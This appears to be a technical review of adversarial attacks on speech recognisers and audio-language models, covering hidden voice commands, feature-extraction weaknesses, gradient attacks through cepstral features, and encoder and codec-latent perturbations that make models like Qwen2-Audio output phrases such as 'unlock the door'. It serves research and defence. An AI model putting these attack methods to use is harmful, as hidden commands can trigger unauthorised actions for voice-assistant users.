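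3. Compare these versions with the saved input, both pixel by pixel and by running the model on each. If the model can read text, have it transcribe the original and the reduced versions, and include a few smaller sizes.
4. Run the same comparison on ordinary pictures to set the alarm threshold, because resizing methods also differ slightly on sharp edges and fine textures.

If the saved input clearly differs from the area-scaled version, the image may have been made to exploit gaps between the pixels that the resizing kernel samples. If all the reduced versions agree but contain text that the original doesn't seem to have, a coarse pattern hidden under texture is the more likely cause. Comparing resizing methods at a single size would miss this second case.

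The developer can also test the resizing step without any suspicious pictures. They fill a picture with independent random noise around medium grey, send it through the pipeline, and divide the standard deviation of the brightness before resizing by the standard deviation afterwards. Because averaging pixels reduces the noise, the quotient estimates how many times larger an ℓ2 change an attacker needs to shift one output pixel than with a scaler that keeps single pixels. For a reduction from 1024 to 224 pixels per side, it should be 1 for nearest-neighbour scaling, about 1.5 for OpenCV's bilinear method and about 4.6 for area scaling. The developer should repeat the test with the largest permitted upload and with a ratio of exactly 3, where the quotient for OpenCV's bilinear method drops to 1.

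## Checking what cepstral coefficients leave out of speech

A reviewer can look at the small picture that an image model receives. Speech features are harder to inspect because they are a table of numbers that nobody can listen to directly. The reviewer has to work out what each stage of the computation drops. For decades, these numbers have usually been mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Their design imitates human hearing in some respects, but they leave out a great deal that people hear.

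### The eight stages

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes the version in CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser. Other systems use slightly different numbers.

1. Band limiting. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can only represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz (cycles per second), so the system filters out everything higher. Most people hear sounds well above 8,000 hertz and would notice a loud tone there.
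2. Short windows. Sphinx cuts the recording into frames of 410 samples (26 milliseconds), starts a new frame every 160 samples and fades the ends of each one. Little is lost, because the neighbouring frames cover the faded parts.
3. Fourier transform. This rewrites a frame as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which is its position in its cycle. Nothing is lost, because the step is reversible.
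4. Magnitude. The system keeps the squared strength of 257 waves and discards their phases. People barely notice some phase changes, but they hear clicks and roughness when the phases jump about from moment to moment.
5. Mel filters. The system adds the 257 values into 40 overlapping bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. This follows the mel scale, which reflects how coarsely people distinguish high frequencies. A steady tone and a hiss can give a wide band the same energy, though any listener can tell them apart.
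6. Logarithm. This is reversible, but it changes which differences count as large.
7. Cosine transform. This describes the 40 logarithms as a sum of smooth and rippled patterns, and is reversible too.
8. Truncation. Sphinx keeps the 13 smoothest patterns. If a change raises and lowers neighbouring bands alternately by the same amount, more than 99% of its squared size disappears here. Much of the voice's pitch disappears with the ripples, so a listener would notice if someone altered it.

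The coefficients of a frame x are C log(B‖Ax‖²), where the squaring and the logarithm are taken entry by entry. A applies the fading and the Fourier transform, B applies the mel filters, and C applies the truncated cosine transform.

Sphinx then subtracts a running average from each coefficient. Doubling the volume of a whole recording adds the same constant to every logarithm, so this subtraction largely cancels that constant. Sphinx also appends estimates of how fast the coefficients change, which brings the total to 39 numbers per frame but adds no new information about the sound.

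### Order within a window

The magnitude stage can lose the order of the samples. The Fourier magnitudes of the samples 1, 2, 3, 4 are 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. The reversed samples 4, 3, 2, 1 have exactly the same magnitudes.

Overlapping windows make this harder to exploit, because a reversal that leaves one window's magnitudes unchanged can change those of the next. Suppose the samples 1 and 2 follow the first four, and a second window starts at the third sample. It originally contains 3, 4, 1, 2, which again gives magnitudes of 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. If an attacker reverses the first four samples, the second window contains 2, 1, 1, 2, and its magnitudes become 6, 1.41, 0 and 1.41.

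Each new frame in Sphinx adds 160 samples and produces 257 magnitudes, which are usually enough to determine the samples apart from their overall sign. The later stages reduce those magnitudes to 13 coefficients so, by a rough count, small changes to the samples along at least 147 of every 160 dimensions leave the coefficients unchanged to a first approximation. The overlap between frames rules out the simplest collisions, but the mel filters and the truncation allow many others.

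### Quiet bands are cheap to change

The logarithm amplifies small changes where there is little energy, as in the earlier example of a near-silent passage. Raising a band's energy from 0.001 to 0.01 increases its natural logarithm by 2.30, the same as raising it from 1 to 10. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the rise in the quiet band takes a waveform change with an ℓ2 norm about 32 times smaller.

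Feature extraction takes the logarithm of the energy in each band because human hearing is roughly logarithmic. But people can't hear sounds below a certain level, which rises when a louder sound is present, and the plain logarithm has no such limit. An attacker can therefore change the features a lot by altering bands that are too quiet for a listener to hear. Software often sets a minimum energy before taking the logarithm, and a reviewer should check its value because it limits how much these small alterations are amplified.

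The coefficients leave out some of what people hear, so an attacker can make a spoken command unintelligible to people without changing the coefficients much. The coefficients also respond to things that people don't hear, which lets an attacker hide a command beneath ordinary speech or music, and this second attack needs a different defence from the first.

### Rebuilding commands from their coefficients

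In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues tried the first kind of attack on Google Now, a voice assistant. They computed the coefficients of a spoken command, with settings coarser than usual, and converted them back to sound, using noise to fill in whatever the coefficients had left out. The resulting sound keeps the information a recogniser needs but loses much of what people use to understand speech.

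All the altered commands the researchers selected worked on a Samsung phone about 30 centimetres from the speakers in a quiet room. The researchers then paid crowd workers to write down what they heard. More than 95% of the transcriptions of the original "OK Google" were perfect, while those of the altered version included "ok cocoa". Well-known names were easier to recognise after alteration, and more people recognised "Facebook" than "xkcd", a less popular website.

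Vaidya and colleagues report that the typical answer for the altered "OK Google" had as many wrong speech sounds as the phrase contains. They put the phrase's length at two speech sounds, but it has about eight, so it's unclear how far off the answers were. They also chose the commands partly because earlier crowd workers had found them difficult. That makes the average less informative about the method, though a real attacker could select commands the same way.

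Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack under harder conditions, with recorded background noise and two phones about three metres from the speakers. Four of the researchers, who did not know which version the worker had heard, judged whether each transcription meant the same as the command.

| Command | Phones recognised original, altered | People understood original, altered |
|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90%, 95% | 89%, 22% |
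| Turn on airplane mode | 75%, 45% | 69%, 24% |
| Call 911 | 90%, 40% | 87%, 94% |

The attack failed in the last row, where people understood the altered command slightly better than the original. The researchers had believed the altered command was unintelligible, but they knew what it said. Americans may also recognise this phrase particularly easily. The attack stopped working beyond 3.5 metres.

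In a second experiment, Carlini and colleagues used full knowledge of Sphinx. They first searched for sounds that matched the coefficients of a normal command, but the results were no better than before. They then dropped this requirement and searched for any sound that Sphinx's statistical model would assign to the right speech sounds, using as few frames as possible for each. Only 1 of 377 listeners' transcriptions had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. One such command worked 82 times out of 100 when played from half a metre away.

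Computing the command for this attack took 32 hours, and the researchers fitted it to one particular loudspeaker in a room with almost no background noise.

### Twelve systems, without a listening test

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, wanted an attack that needs no knowledge of the classifier and works in seconds. They changed recordings in four ways:

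- They reversed short pieces of the recording in time, which makes the waveform jump at every boundary. A listener hears noise, but the magnitudes change less than the sound does.
- They replaced the phases with random ones and kept the magnitudes.
- They added loud tones above 8,000 hertz, which distract a listener and which the system filters out.
- They sped the speech up. Feature extraction doesn't discard this change, but recognisers tolerate fast speech better than people do.

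The attack succeeded against all 12 systems, seven of them proprietary. Ten transcribe speech, and two, both from Microsoft's Azure service, recognise speakers. The attack counted as successful if the researchers found at least one altered version of each tested phrase that the system still handled correctly. They could try many versions, although they needed fewer than ten queries for the proprietary systems. The phrases were short, and for one recogniser the researchers had to take them from its training data because it couldn't transcribe even the unaltered commands.

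They also played altered commands through a loudspeaker to seven of the transcription systems, with the microphone one foot (30 centimetres) away. They tried four phrases on each of six systems, and 20 of the 24 attempts succeeded. All 15 attempts on the seventh system, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, succeeded. They tested the speaker recognition systems only with audio files, so the results don't show whether an altered voice would pass speaker recognition when played through a loudspeaker.

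The evidence on whether people understand the commands is much weaker. Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test. They used the candidates' settings to narrow them to fewer than ten, picked the one that sounded worst, and cited research on hearing to argue that such sounds are hard to understand. They objected to using crowd workers because researchers can't control the workers' age, first language or equipment.

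Those are fair criticisms of an exact percentage, but they don't justify having no measurement. The "call 911" result shows how badly experimenters can misjudge their own recordings. On the web page with their samples, Abdullah and colleagues warn that the audio becomes understandable as soon as the listener knows the text, so they withhold it. This matters in practice because someone who expects a particular command, such as their own assistant's wake phrase, may recognise it.

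### Can a more robust classifier help?

Abdullah and colleagues claim that making the classifier more robust won't easily stop these attacks, because the features it receives are "virtually identical" with and without the attack. This is right for the added high tones, provided the filter removes them completely, because the altered and original recordings then produce the same features.

The argument is weaker for the reversed pieces because they lasted only a few milliseconds, while a frame lasts 20 milliseconds or more. Reversing a whole frame preserves its magnitudes, but reversing several pieces within it generally doesn't. For example, the six samples 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 have magnitudes 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. Reversing each pair gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with magnitudes 2, 1.73, 1, 0, 1, 1.73.

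The measured results also suggest that the features changed, because recognisers differed in which altered versions they transcribed correctly. If the features had stayed the same, every recogniser that transcribed the original correctly would have done so for every altered version. The shortest pieces that worked over the air were more than three times as long for Microsoft's Bing as for Houndify, another commercial service. One version of Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, failed on all the most distorted samples when a loudspeaker played them, so the researchers had to use milder ones. They suspect that its training data contained too little noisy speech, which would mean that the classifier's training affected the result.

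Carlini and colleagues' experiment with Sphinx supports the same conclusion. When the researchers matched the coefficients of a normal command, people partly understood the resulting sounds. The researchers produced unintelligible commands by changing the coefficients within limits that the statistical model accepted.

The claim is still correct in practice, but for a different reason. A classifier is usually called robust if it keeps its answer when someone distorts the input. An attacker with a hidden command wants this robustness, because the attack needs the system to recognise "open the door" in the distorted version as it does in the original. Training a recogniser to tolerate more distortion could therefore make the attack easier. Jacobsen and colleagues described this problem for images as excessive invariance; for speech, the oracle is a listener.

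A separate classifier that decides whether a sound is natural speech can help, especially if it uses information that the recogniser's features leave out. Carlini and colleagues built one from several kinds of audio features. It detected 99.8% of the commands rebuilt from coefficients and wrongly rejected 0.2% of ordinary ones. It detected 69.3% of the commands made with full knowledge of Sphinx, none of which were in its training data. None of these commands was designed to evade the detector, so it would probably catch fewer from an attacker who knew about it.

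### Checking that a person is speaking

The most direct defence against a hidden command is to check that it came from a living person. Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017) put a vibration sensor into glasses, earbuds or a necklace in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*. Their system compares the vibrations of the wearer's body with the sound at the microphone, and passes on only the parts of the sound that match. Because it compares the signals themselves rather than a short list of features, making a sound with the same coefficients as a spoken command doesn't help the attacker.

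Feng and colleagues report that, in tests with 18 people and 30 commands, the system recognised more than 97% of the wearer's commands, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. It also blocked altered commands and recordings of the owner. However, the owner has to wear the sensor, and guests can't use the assistant.

Detecting loudspeakers doesn't require a wearable. Abdullah and colleagues mention a proposed method that looks for very low frequencies, between 20 and 60 hertz, which loudspeakers produce and most voices don't. They didn't test it, but they expect such checks to work fairly well against their attack and also to reject some legitimate commands. They did test ordinary software that separates speech from noise. It found the speech in all 36 altered recordings, so it would have let them through.

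Checking the speaker's identity is not a substitute. In the attacks on the two Azure systems, altered recordings of the victim still passed as the victim's voice.

Carlini and colleagues also tried degrading the audio slightly, on the theory that a hidden command is already close to the limit of what the recogniser can handle. Randomly removing 8% of the samples reduced correct transcription of altered commands from 41.7% to 26.6% and lowered accuracy on normal speech by about one percentage point. Removing 20% reduced correct transcription of altered commands to 7.5%, but lowered accuracy on normal speech by 14 points. With 8% removed, an attacker who can repeat the command will soon succeed.

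Asking the user to confirm risky commands helps here, as it does against text hidden in pictures, but a fixed spoken "yes" is useless because the attacker can hide that as well. Spoken puzzles were also ineffective, as Google's speech recogniser perfectly solved more than half of the challenges in both systems that Carlini and colleagues tested. Confirmation on a screen or with a button doesn't have this weakness.

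### Removing what people can't hear

Hearing-based filtering works against the second kind of attack, in which the attacker hides a command beneath ordinary sound. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) added two filters to Kaldi and retrained it. One keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 hertz. The other uses the MPEG-1 audio standard's model of hearing to estimate which parts of the spectrum are too quiet to hear next to the other sounds present, and sets them to zero.

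In their first experiment, Eisenhofer and colleagues showed that the ordinary recogniser had been using sounds that people can't hear. When they removed these sounds from the input without retraining the recogniser, the share of wrong words rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Retraining on filtered speech reduced it to 6.50%, and adding the frequency limit reduced it further to 6.10%, so the recogniser could replace most of the information it lost.

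They then attacked the system with full knowledge of both filters, trying to make it transcribe 50 recordings of ordinary sentences as "send secret financial report". The signal-to-noise ratio in the next table compares the energy of the original speech with that of the perturbation. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in energy, and a negative value means that the perturbation is stronger than the speech.

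| System | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, perturbation hidden below the hearing threshold | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filter at the hearing threshold | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter 6 dB above the threshold | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filter 12 dB above the threshold | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter 14 dB above the threshold | 0 of 50 | – |

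At the hearing threshold, the filter prevented no attacks and made the perturbations only slightly stronger. It had large effects only when it also removed sounds that people can hear, and at the strictest setting the share of wrong words rose to 7.83%. Eisenhofer and colleagues emphasise that the perturbation increased by an average of 24.33 decibels. That figure is the difference between the second and fifth rows, so it is based on only two successful attacks.

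The attack may also be weaker than it looks. It follows gradients back through the filter, but the gradient is zero for any part of the spectrum that the filter currently removes. The gradient therefore doesn't show that making such a part a little louder would get it past the filter. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might succeed where theirs failed.

In a listening test, 355 people rated the sound quality of successful examples against the original. Participants clearly heard the perturbations made for the filtered system and rated those recordings much lower, whether the original sound was speech, music or birdsong. But the test didn't measure whether they understood the hidden command or would have suspected one.

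That limits what the filter can do about the unintelligible commands described earlier, because those were audible from the start. Their added tones lie in a range that the recogniser already discards, so more filtering would only remove what is already being removed. Eisenhofer and colleagues call their work a first step towards the final aim of features so close to human hearing that a person would understand any command the system recognises.

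For now, a reviewer should match the defence to the attack. Hearing-based filtering makes hidden perturbations easier to notice, and liveness checks address sounds that people hear but don't understand. An inexpensive extra check is to record at a higher sampling rate than the recogniser needs and look for strong tones above the recogniser's frequency limit. This would catch the third of Abdullah and colleagues' changes but not the other three.

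### Speech systems of 2025 and 2026

The losses at each stage result from the calculation itself, so they occur in any current system that computes these coefficients. Many neural recognisers stop after the logarithm or learn their features from the waveform. Stopping after the logarithm avoids the truncation but still discards the phases and everything above the frequency limit, and a little added energy can still change the values for quiet bands substantially.

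Success rates from these experiments, such as "all 12 systems", are no evidence about products sold today, because the experiments used recognisers available between about 2015 and 2021 and companies have since replaced many of them. It is unclear whether the rates would now be higher or lower. Training on more varied and noisier speech probably makes a recogniser better at understanding distorted commands, but newer products may also have better checks on who is speaking and what a spoken command is allowed to do.

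A reviewer can check a particular product with a modest test. The altered recordings published by both research groups are a convenient start, though new samples may work even if these old ones fail. The reviewer should play the sounds through a loudspeaker at realistic distances, because sounds that work as audio files may not work in a room. People who have never seen the text should then write down what they hear, with each person hearing only one version of each command. The product has a problem if it carries out commands that most of these listeners can't write down.

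## Choosing between waveforms, spectrograms and learned codes for audio

An engineer worried about what cepstral coefficients discard can use other inputs. A *spectrogram* comes from an earlier stage of the same computation. It is a table of the strength of each frequency in each frame, which a network can process like a picture. A mel spectrogram adds these strengths into bands but skips the cosine transform and the truncation. Some networks take the waveform itself. Many recent systems use learned codes, numbers that a separate neural network computes from the sound.

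Researchers have attacked classifiers trained on most of these types of input, and some recommend one type as safer than another. Their measurements rarely support these recommendations, mainly because the attacks they compared weren't equally strong.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should use the same recordings for every representation and, as far as possible, similar classifiers. It should also apply the same limit to how much each attack can change the waveform, because equal changes in two kinds of features can require very different changes to the sound. The usual measure of the change is the signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 decibels, the perturbation has a tenth of the sound's amplitude.

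A fair comparison also needs an attack adapted to each representation. If a tester computes a perturbation for a spectrogram network and then tries the same sound on a waveform network, the first network faces a white-box attack and the second only a transferred one, which is usually weaker. The waveform network would then look safer even if direct attacks could fool both equally easily. Random noise of the same strength is a useful control, because a classifier that fails on it may just handle noise poorly.

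### Spectrograms that no sound produces

Many attacks on audio classifiers change the spectrogram directly. Because neighbouring frames share samples, the result may not be the spectrogram of any sound.

If a spectrogram uses frames of four samples, with a new frame every two samples, a recording in which every sample is 1 has the magnitudes 4, 0, 0, 0 in each frame. An attacker might raise the 4 in the second frame to 4.4. The first frame's magnitudes require its samples to be all 1 or all −1, while the second frame's now require its samples to be all 1.1 or all −1.1. The frames share two samples, which can't meet both conditions, so no recording has the altered spectrogram.

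Software that turns the table back into sound typically averages the frames where they overlap, which gives the samples 1, 1, 1.05, 1.05, 1.1, 1.1. If the classifier computes a spectrogram from this sound, the first entries of the two frames are 4.1 and 4.3, so only half of the intended difference remains.

The phases cause a second problem. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues turned five seconds of music, or 110,250 samples, into a table of 431 by 257 magnitudes. Converting such a table to sound also requires a phase for each magnitude. An attacker who started from a real recording can reuse its phases, and when the researchers rebuilt unaltered music this way, it was practically identical to the original, at more than 90 decibels. But there are about twice as many magnitudes and phases as samples, so if the attacker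 changes the magnitudes and keeps the phases, the combination almost never belongs to a real sound.

Mel spectrograms are harder to invert because each band merges several frequencies. Koerich and colleagues had to estimate the phases with an iterative method. Even unaltered music had an average signal-to-noise ratio of only 8.7 decibels after reconstruction, which means the error had more than a third of the music's amplitude, so they didn't test the waveform network on audio rebuilt from mel spectrograms.

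### Passing gradients to the waveform

An attacker can avoid inversion by changing the waveform and using the extractor only to calculate how. The formula for one frame's cepstral coefficients was C log(B‖Ax‖²), with the Fourier transform in A, the mel filters in B and the truncated cosine transform in C. Let g be the gradient at the coefficients, which gives the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The attacker carries it back in four steps:

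1. Multiply g by Cᵀ, which gives one number for each mel band.
2. Divide each number by the energy E in that band, because the derivative of log E is 1/E.
3. Multiply by Bᵀ to spread the result over the Fourier frequencies.
4. Multiply each frequency's value by twice the corresponding entry of Ax, apply the conjugate transpose of A and keep the real part.

The attacker adds up the results for overlapping frames, changes the waveform slightly and repeats the computation. The magnitude stage discards the phases, but the attacker doesn't have to recover them because they are still in the waveform. Each changed waveform is a real sound, so every change it makes to the features is realisable.

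In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an influential early attack on DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser. According to *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), Carlini and Wagner used white-box gradients to make recognisers of this type transcribe a harmless recording as any phrase they chose. They optimised the waveform rather than the features, so the feature extractor did not block the attack. Kassis and Hengartner later used the same principle against detectors of synthetic speech.

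### Music: a direct attack and a transferred one

Koerich and colleagues trained one network on spectrograms and another on waveforms to recognise ten music genres, using 1,000 clips of 30 seconds each. They attacked the spectrogram network with full knowledge of it. They then converted the altered plain spectrograms to audio, reusing the original phases, and gave that audio to the waveform network.

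| Network and input | Accuracy without attack | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, mel spectrogram | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |
| Spectrogram network, plain spectrogram | 75.84% | 17.35% | 11.58% |
| Waveform network, rebuilt audio | 78.29% | 27.91% | 33.35% |

(The last row uses a different rule for combining the predictions for parts of a clip, which changes the results by less than two percentage points.)

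Koerich and colleagues' summary pairs the fall from 81.87% to 12.09% with the fall from 78.29% to 27.91%. These figures come from different spectrograms and different attacks, so they don't measure the effect of the same perturbation on both spectrogram and sound. The 12.09% figure applies only to an attacker who can insert a table into the system after feature extraction. The researchers don't report whether the rebuilt audio still fools the spectrogram network after passing through that network's own feature extractor.

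The waveform network did better under attack, but this comparison meets only the first requirement, using the same data. The attack limit applied to the spectrogram, and nobody attacked the waveform network directly. Nobody tested random noise either, although the perturbations were fairly loud, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.6 decibels for the single-step attack and 20.2 for the iterative one. In a small listening test, four people noticed a difference in every pair of recordings, though most described it as slight background noise.

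The single-step attack transferred better even though it did less damage to the spectrogram network. Hsain and colleagues saw the same pattern with gradient histograms. Loudness may again be part of the reason, because the single-step perturbation had almost twice the amplitude.

### Environmental sounds: attacks on a picture

The extractor's settings may matter as much as its type. In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) varied these settings for three datasets of sounds such as sirens, drilling and barking dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 network on each version and ran six white-box attacks on each trained network.

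With cepstral coefficients, varying the sampling rate between 8,000 and 24,000 hertz changed accuracy by only two to three percentage points. The lowest rate was the most accurate on two of the three datasets. This may be because the same number of coefficients has to describe a wider range of frequencies at higher rates. Esmaeilpour and colleagues suggest that a high rate might filter out low frequencies, but this is less likely because a high rate doesn't remove any.

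On the smallest dataset, the most accurate setting was also the easiest to fool for five of the six attacks. Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude from this and similar results that accuracy and robustness are inversely related. Two of their other findings don't fit this pattern. Networks with 13 coefficients were 14% less accurate than those with 20 or more, yet attacking them took less computation. Wavelet spectrograms, which are made by analysing the sound with short wave-like patterns instead of steady waves, gave the highest accuracy, and attacks succeeded slightly less often against them.

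The attacks nearly always succeeded, with fooling scores mostly between 0.90 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest difference was in computation, with the most computationally intensive attack needing about 1,100 to 3,800 gradient computations against cepstral coefficients and 4,000 to 4,900 against wavelets. The extra computation would hardly slow down an attacker with a graphics card.

This study also used the same data throughout, but the attacks changed pictures of the spectrograms, resized to 128 by 128 pixels, and the researchers set no common limit on the change to the sound. When they trained networks on the same kinds of spectrogram drawn with a different colour scale, the average fooling scores fell to between 0.61 and 0.88, and accuracy fell too. The choice of colours has no effect on the sound, so a limit measured in pixels is a poor guide to how much an attacker would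 have to change a recording.

A spectrogram that keeps magnitudes but not phases does not correspond one to one with a waveform. Esmaeilpour and colleagues regard spectrograms and waveforms as convertible one to one, so they treat turning a spectrogram into sound as easy. An earlier version of the same work, *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020), calls the spectrogram a lossy operation.

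They recommend cepstral coefficients to anyone concerned about attacks transferring between networks, although an attacker still has a good chance of success against them. Averaged over their datasets and three architectures, 58% of attacks on cepstral pictures transferred, compared with 62% for Fourier spectrograms and 69% for wavelets.

They also attacked waveform networks directly and reduced performance by about 30% on average. Multiplying the altered audio by a small random factor restored the correct label. The perturbations may have been fragile, but the attack wasn't designed to withstand volume changes. An adapted attack would search for perturbations that still work when the volume varies randomly.

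### Synthetic speech: transfer in one direction

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*, come closer to a fair test. They altered synthetic speech from the ASVspoof 2021 benchmark so that a detector would accept it as human. All their adversarial examples were waveforms, with similar signal-to-noise ratios of 38 to 40 decibels. (Their printed formula would give half the usual number of decibels, but the step size of the attack suggests that the figures are ordinary decibels.)

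The next table shows how often an example that fooled one detector also fooled another. Linear cepstral coefficients use evenly spaced frequency bands instead of mel bands.

| Attack made for | Linear cepstral | Mel cepstral | Spectrogram | Waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cepstral | – | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Mel cepstral | 100% | – | 99% | 0% |
| Spectrogram | 96% | 97% | – | 0% |
| Waveform | 64% | 39% | 99% | – |

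Different extraction settings gave little protection. For example, an attack made for 40 mel coefficients fooled detectors with 30 or 80 coefficients at least 99% of the time.

Deng and colleagues conclude that waveform input is a good defence against attacks made for the other features. But their waveform detector used the RawNet architecture, while the other three were ResNets. Another experiment suggests that the architecture or its training may matter more than the input. When they trained more RawNet detectors on shorter recordings, attacks made for one waveform detector fooled the others at most 1% of the time, even though they all used the same representation.

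The zeros in the last column also don't mean that the waveform detector resists direct attacks. White-box attacks succeeded 92.5% of the time on average. If that average covers the four detectors in the table, they succeeded at least 70% of the time against the waveform detector, because the other three rates can't exceed 100%.

Running two detectors with different inputs would stop some of these transferred attacks, but an attacker can target both. When Deng and colleagues optimised one perturbation against all four detectors, examples transferred to the waveform detector 61% of the time and to the others almost always. The perturbation was still quiet, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 34.3 decibels.

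The 0% transfer to a waveform network seems to contradict the result of Koerich and colleagues, whose waveform network lost most of its accuracy. Loudness could explain much of the difference, because the single-step perturbations in their music experiment had about 15 times the relative amplitude. The tasks and networks also differed, so we cannot tell from these two studies how transfer depends on the representation alone.

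### Attacking only the encoder

An audio-language model answers questions about a recording or follows spoken instructions. It usually has an *encoder*, a neural network that turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, and a language model that takes those vectors as input. Companies often reuse a public encoder such as OpenAI's Whisper, so an attacker may know the encoder even if the rest of the system is secret.

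Ziv and colleagues used this knowledge against Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. They synthesised a spoken command and recorded the encoder's vectors for it. They then searched for a single perturbation that gives any recording nearly the same vectors as the command. The quantity they minimised is the average over all frames of

1 − cos(aₜ, bₜ),

where aₜ is the vector for frame t of the altered recording and bₜ the one for the command. They passed gradients through the encoder and the mel spectrogram to the waveform, without using the language model. This is a search for an approximate collision in the encoder, so training the language model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help it separate recordings whose vectors match.

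Each perturbation was trained on one collection of speech and tested on 1,000 recordings from each of three others. An attack succeeded if the model's transcription exactly matched the target phrase or, for the wake phrase, an alternative spelling of it.

| Target phrase | Telephone-style speech | Read speech | One-second keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% |
| "Unlock the door" | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
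| "I will delete your data" | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |

Five samples of random noise with the same maximum amplitude never succeeded. This rules out chance, but it is an easy control to pass, since noise is unlikely to make any model write "unlock the door". The experiment measured only what the model transcribed, not whether an assistant connected to a lock would open it.

Ziv and colleagues call the perturbation subtle because its amplitude never exceeds 0.02. They don't report a signal-to-noise ratio or a listening test. If speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 and the perturbation's amplitude stays at 0.02 throughout, the ratio is 14 decibels, about the level that listeners noticed in the music experiment. They also didn't test other models with the same encoder, which would have shown how much an attacker gains from knowing a public encoder.

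### Changes in the latent space of a codec

Before audio reaches a model, it has often passed through a *codec*, which compresses it for storage or transmission and rebuilds it afterwards. Opus, common in calls and voice messages, and the older MP3 and AAC formats discard details that listeners barely notice. The discarded details can include an attacker's perturbation, so researchers have studied compression as a defence.

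*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis et al., 2026) describes perturbations that survive much of this compression. The attack uses EnCodec, a neural codec whose encoder E represents each frame of sound as 128 numbers, called its latent representation. Normally the codec rounds these to entries in a learned table before its decoder D rebuilds the sound. The attack skips the rounding and searches for a change δ to the latent representation of a recording x such that the decoded sound D(E(x) + δ), delivered as an ordinary audio file, makes the target model write a chosen phrase.

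During the search, the attack also compressed the sound with Opus at random bitrates. Opus rounds values, which leaves no useful gradient, so the attack ran the real compression in the forward pass but passed gradients back as if the compression had changed nothing.

A comparison attack changed the waveform directly, with the same kind of training and a matching signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 decibels. Both attacks used full knowledge of Qwen2-Audio and were designed to make it write phrases such as a transfer confirmation in response to 50 harmless banking requests.

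| Compression, kilobits per second | Latent attack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 32 | 50% | 16% |
| Opus, 64 | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 192 | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 64 | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 192 | 90% | 22% |
| AAC, 64 to 192 | 2% | 0% |

The latent attack succeeded 88% of the time without compression, so moderate compression with Opus or MP3 hardly affected it. It is less certain that compression removes the waveform perturbation, because Roh and colleagues don't give that attack's success rate without compression. The waveform attack's success rate barely changed between 64 and 192 kilobits per second, but it should have risen if compression had been the main obstacle. The attack may therefore have been weak even without compression.

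The proposed explanation for the latent attack's advantage is frequency. The Jacobian of EnCodec's decoder shows that the latent numbers have almost no effect above 4,000 hertz. Codecs preserve the most detail below that frequency, where random latent changes put about 92% of their energy, adversarial latent changes 88.4%, and waveform changes 70.1%. Within a given frequency range, Opus preserved latent and waveform changes equally well. Frequency therefore explains some of the latent attack's advantage, but most of the waveform attack's energy was also in the well-preserved range.

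Working in the latent space wasn't enough at low bitrates. In a test with 40 music clips, the attack never succeeded at 32 kilobits per second or less when the search left out compression, but it succeeded up to 60% of the time when the search included it. The result also depends on the model. AAC stopped nearly all the banking attacks on Qwen2-Audio, but 54% to 66% of them still worked against Qwen2.5-Omni. Against a third model, Audio Flamingo 3, only 40% to 48% of the banking attacks worked over Opus at 64 kilobits per second or more. The researchers' summary gives 85.5% as an average over three models and three scenarios, but that figure equals the average of four Opus results for Qwen2-Audio on the banking task alone.

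These perturbations are loud. The speech-to-perturbation ratio is 5.8 decibels, which means the perturbation has about half the amplitude of the speech. In one set of music clips, it was on average as strong as the music. An automatic measure suggests that the speech stayed intelligible, but Roh and colleagues report no listening test. Halving the latent limit raised the ratio for speech to 8.5 decibels and lowered the success rate on Qwen2-Audio without compression from 88% to 58%. A perturbation made for one of the three models didn't work on the others.

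The attack by Ziv and colleagues adds its perturbation to the waveform, although Roh and colleagues list it as one that changes the encoder's internal values and so requires access to the running system. Nobody has reported whether the attack survives compression.

### Making the choice

The codec experiment matches the data and the waveform budget better than most of the others, but it compares two ways of searching for an attack, not two inputs for a classifier. Each model received ordinary audio and computed its own features. Some models take a codec's rounded codes as input, but neither of the last two studies attacks such a model. Rounding alone is unlikely to protect it. Ziv and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues that achieved high success rates against audio-language models even though rounding obstructs gradients.

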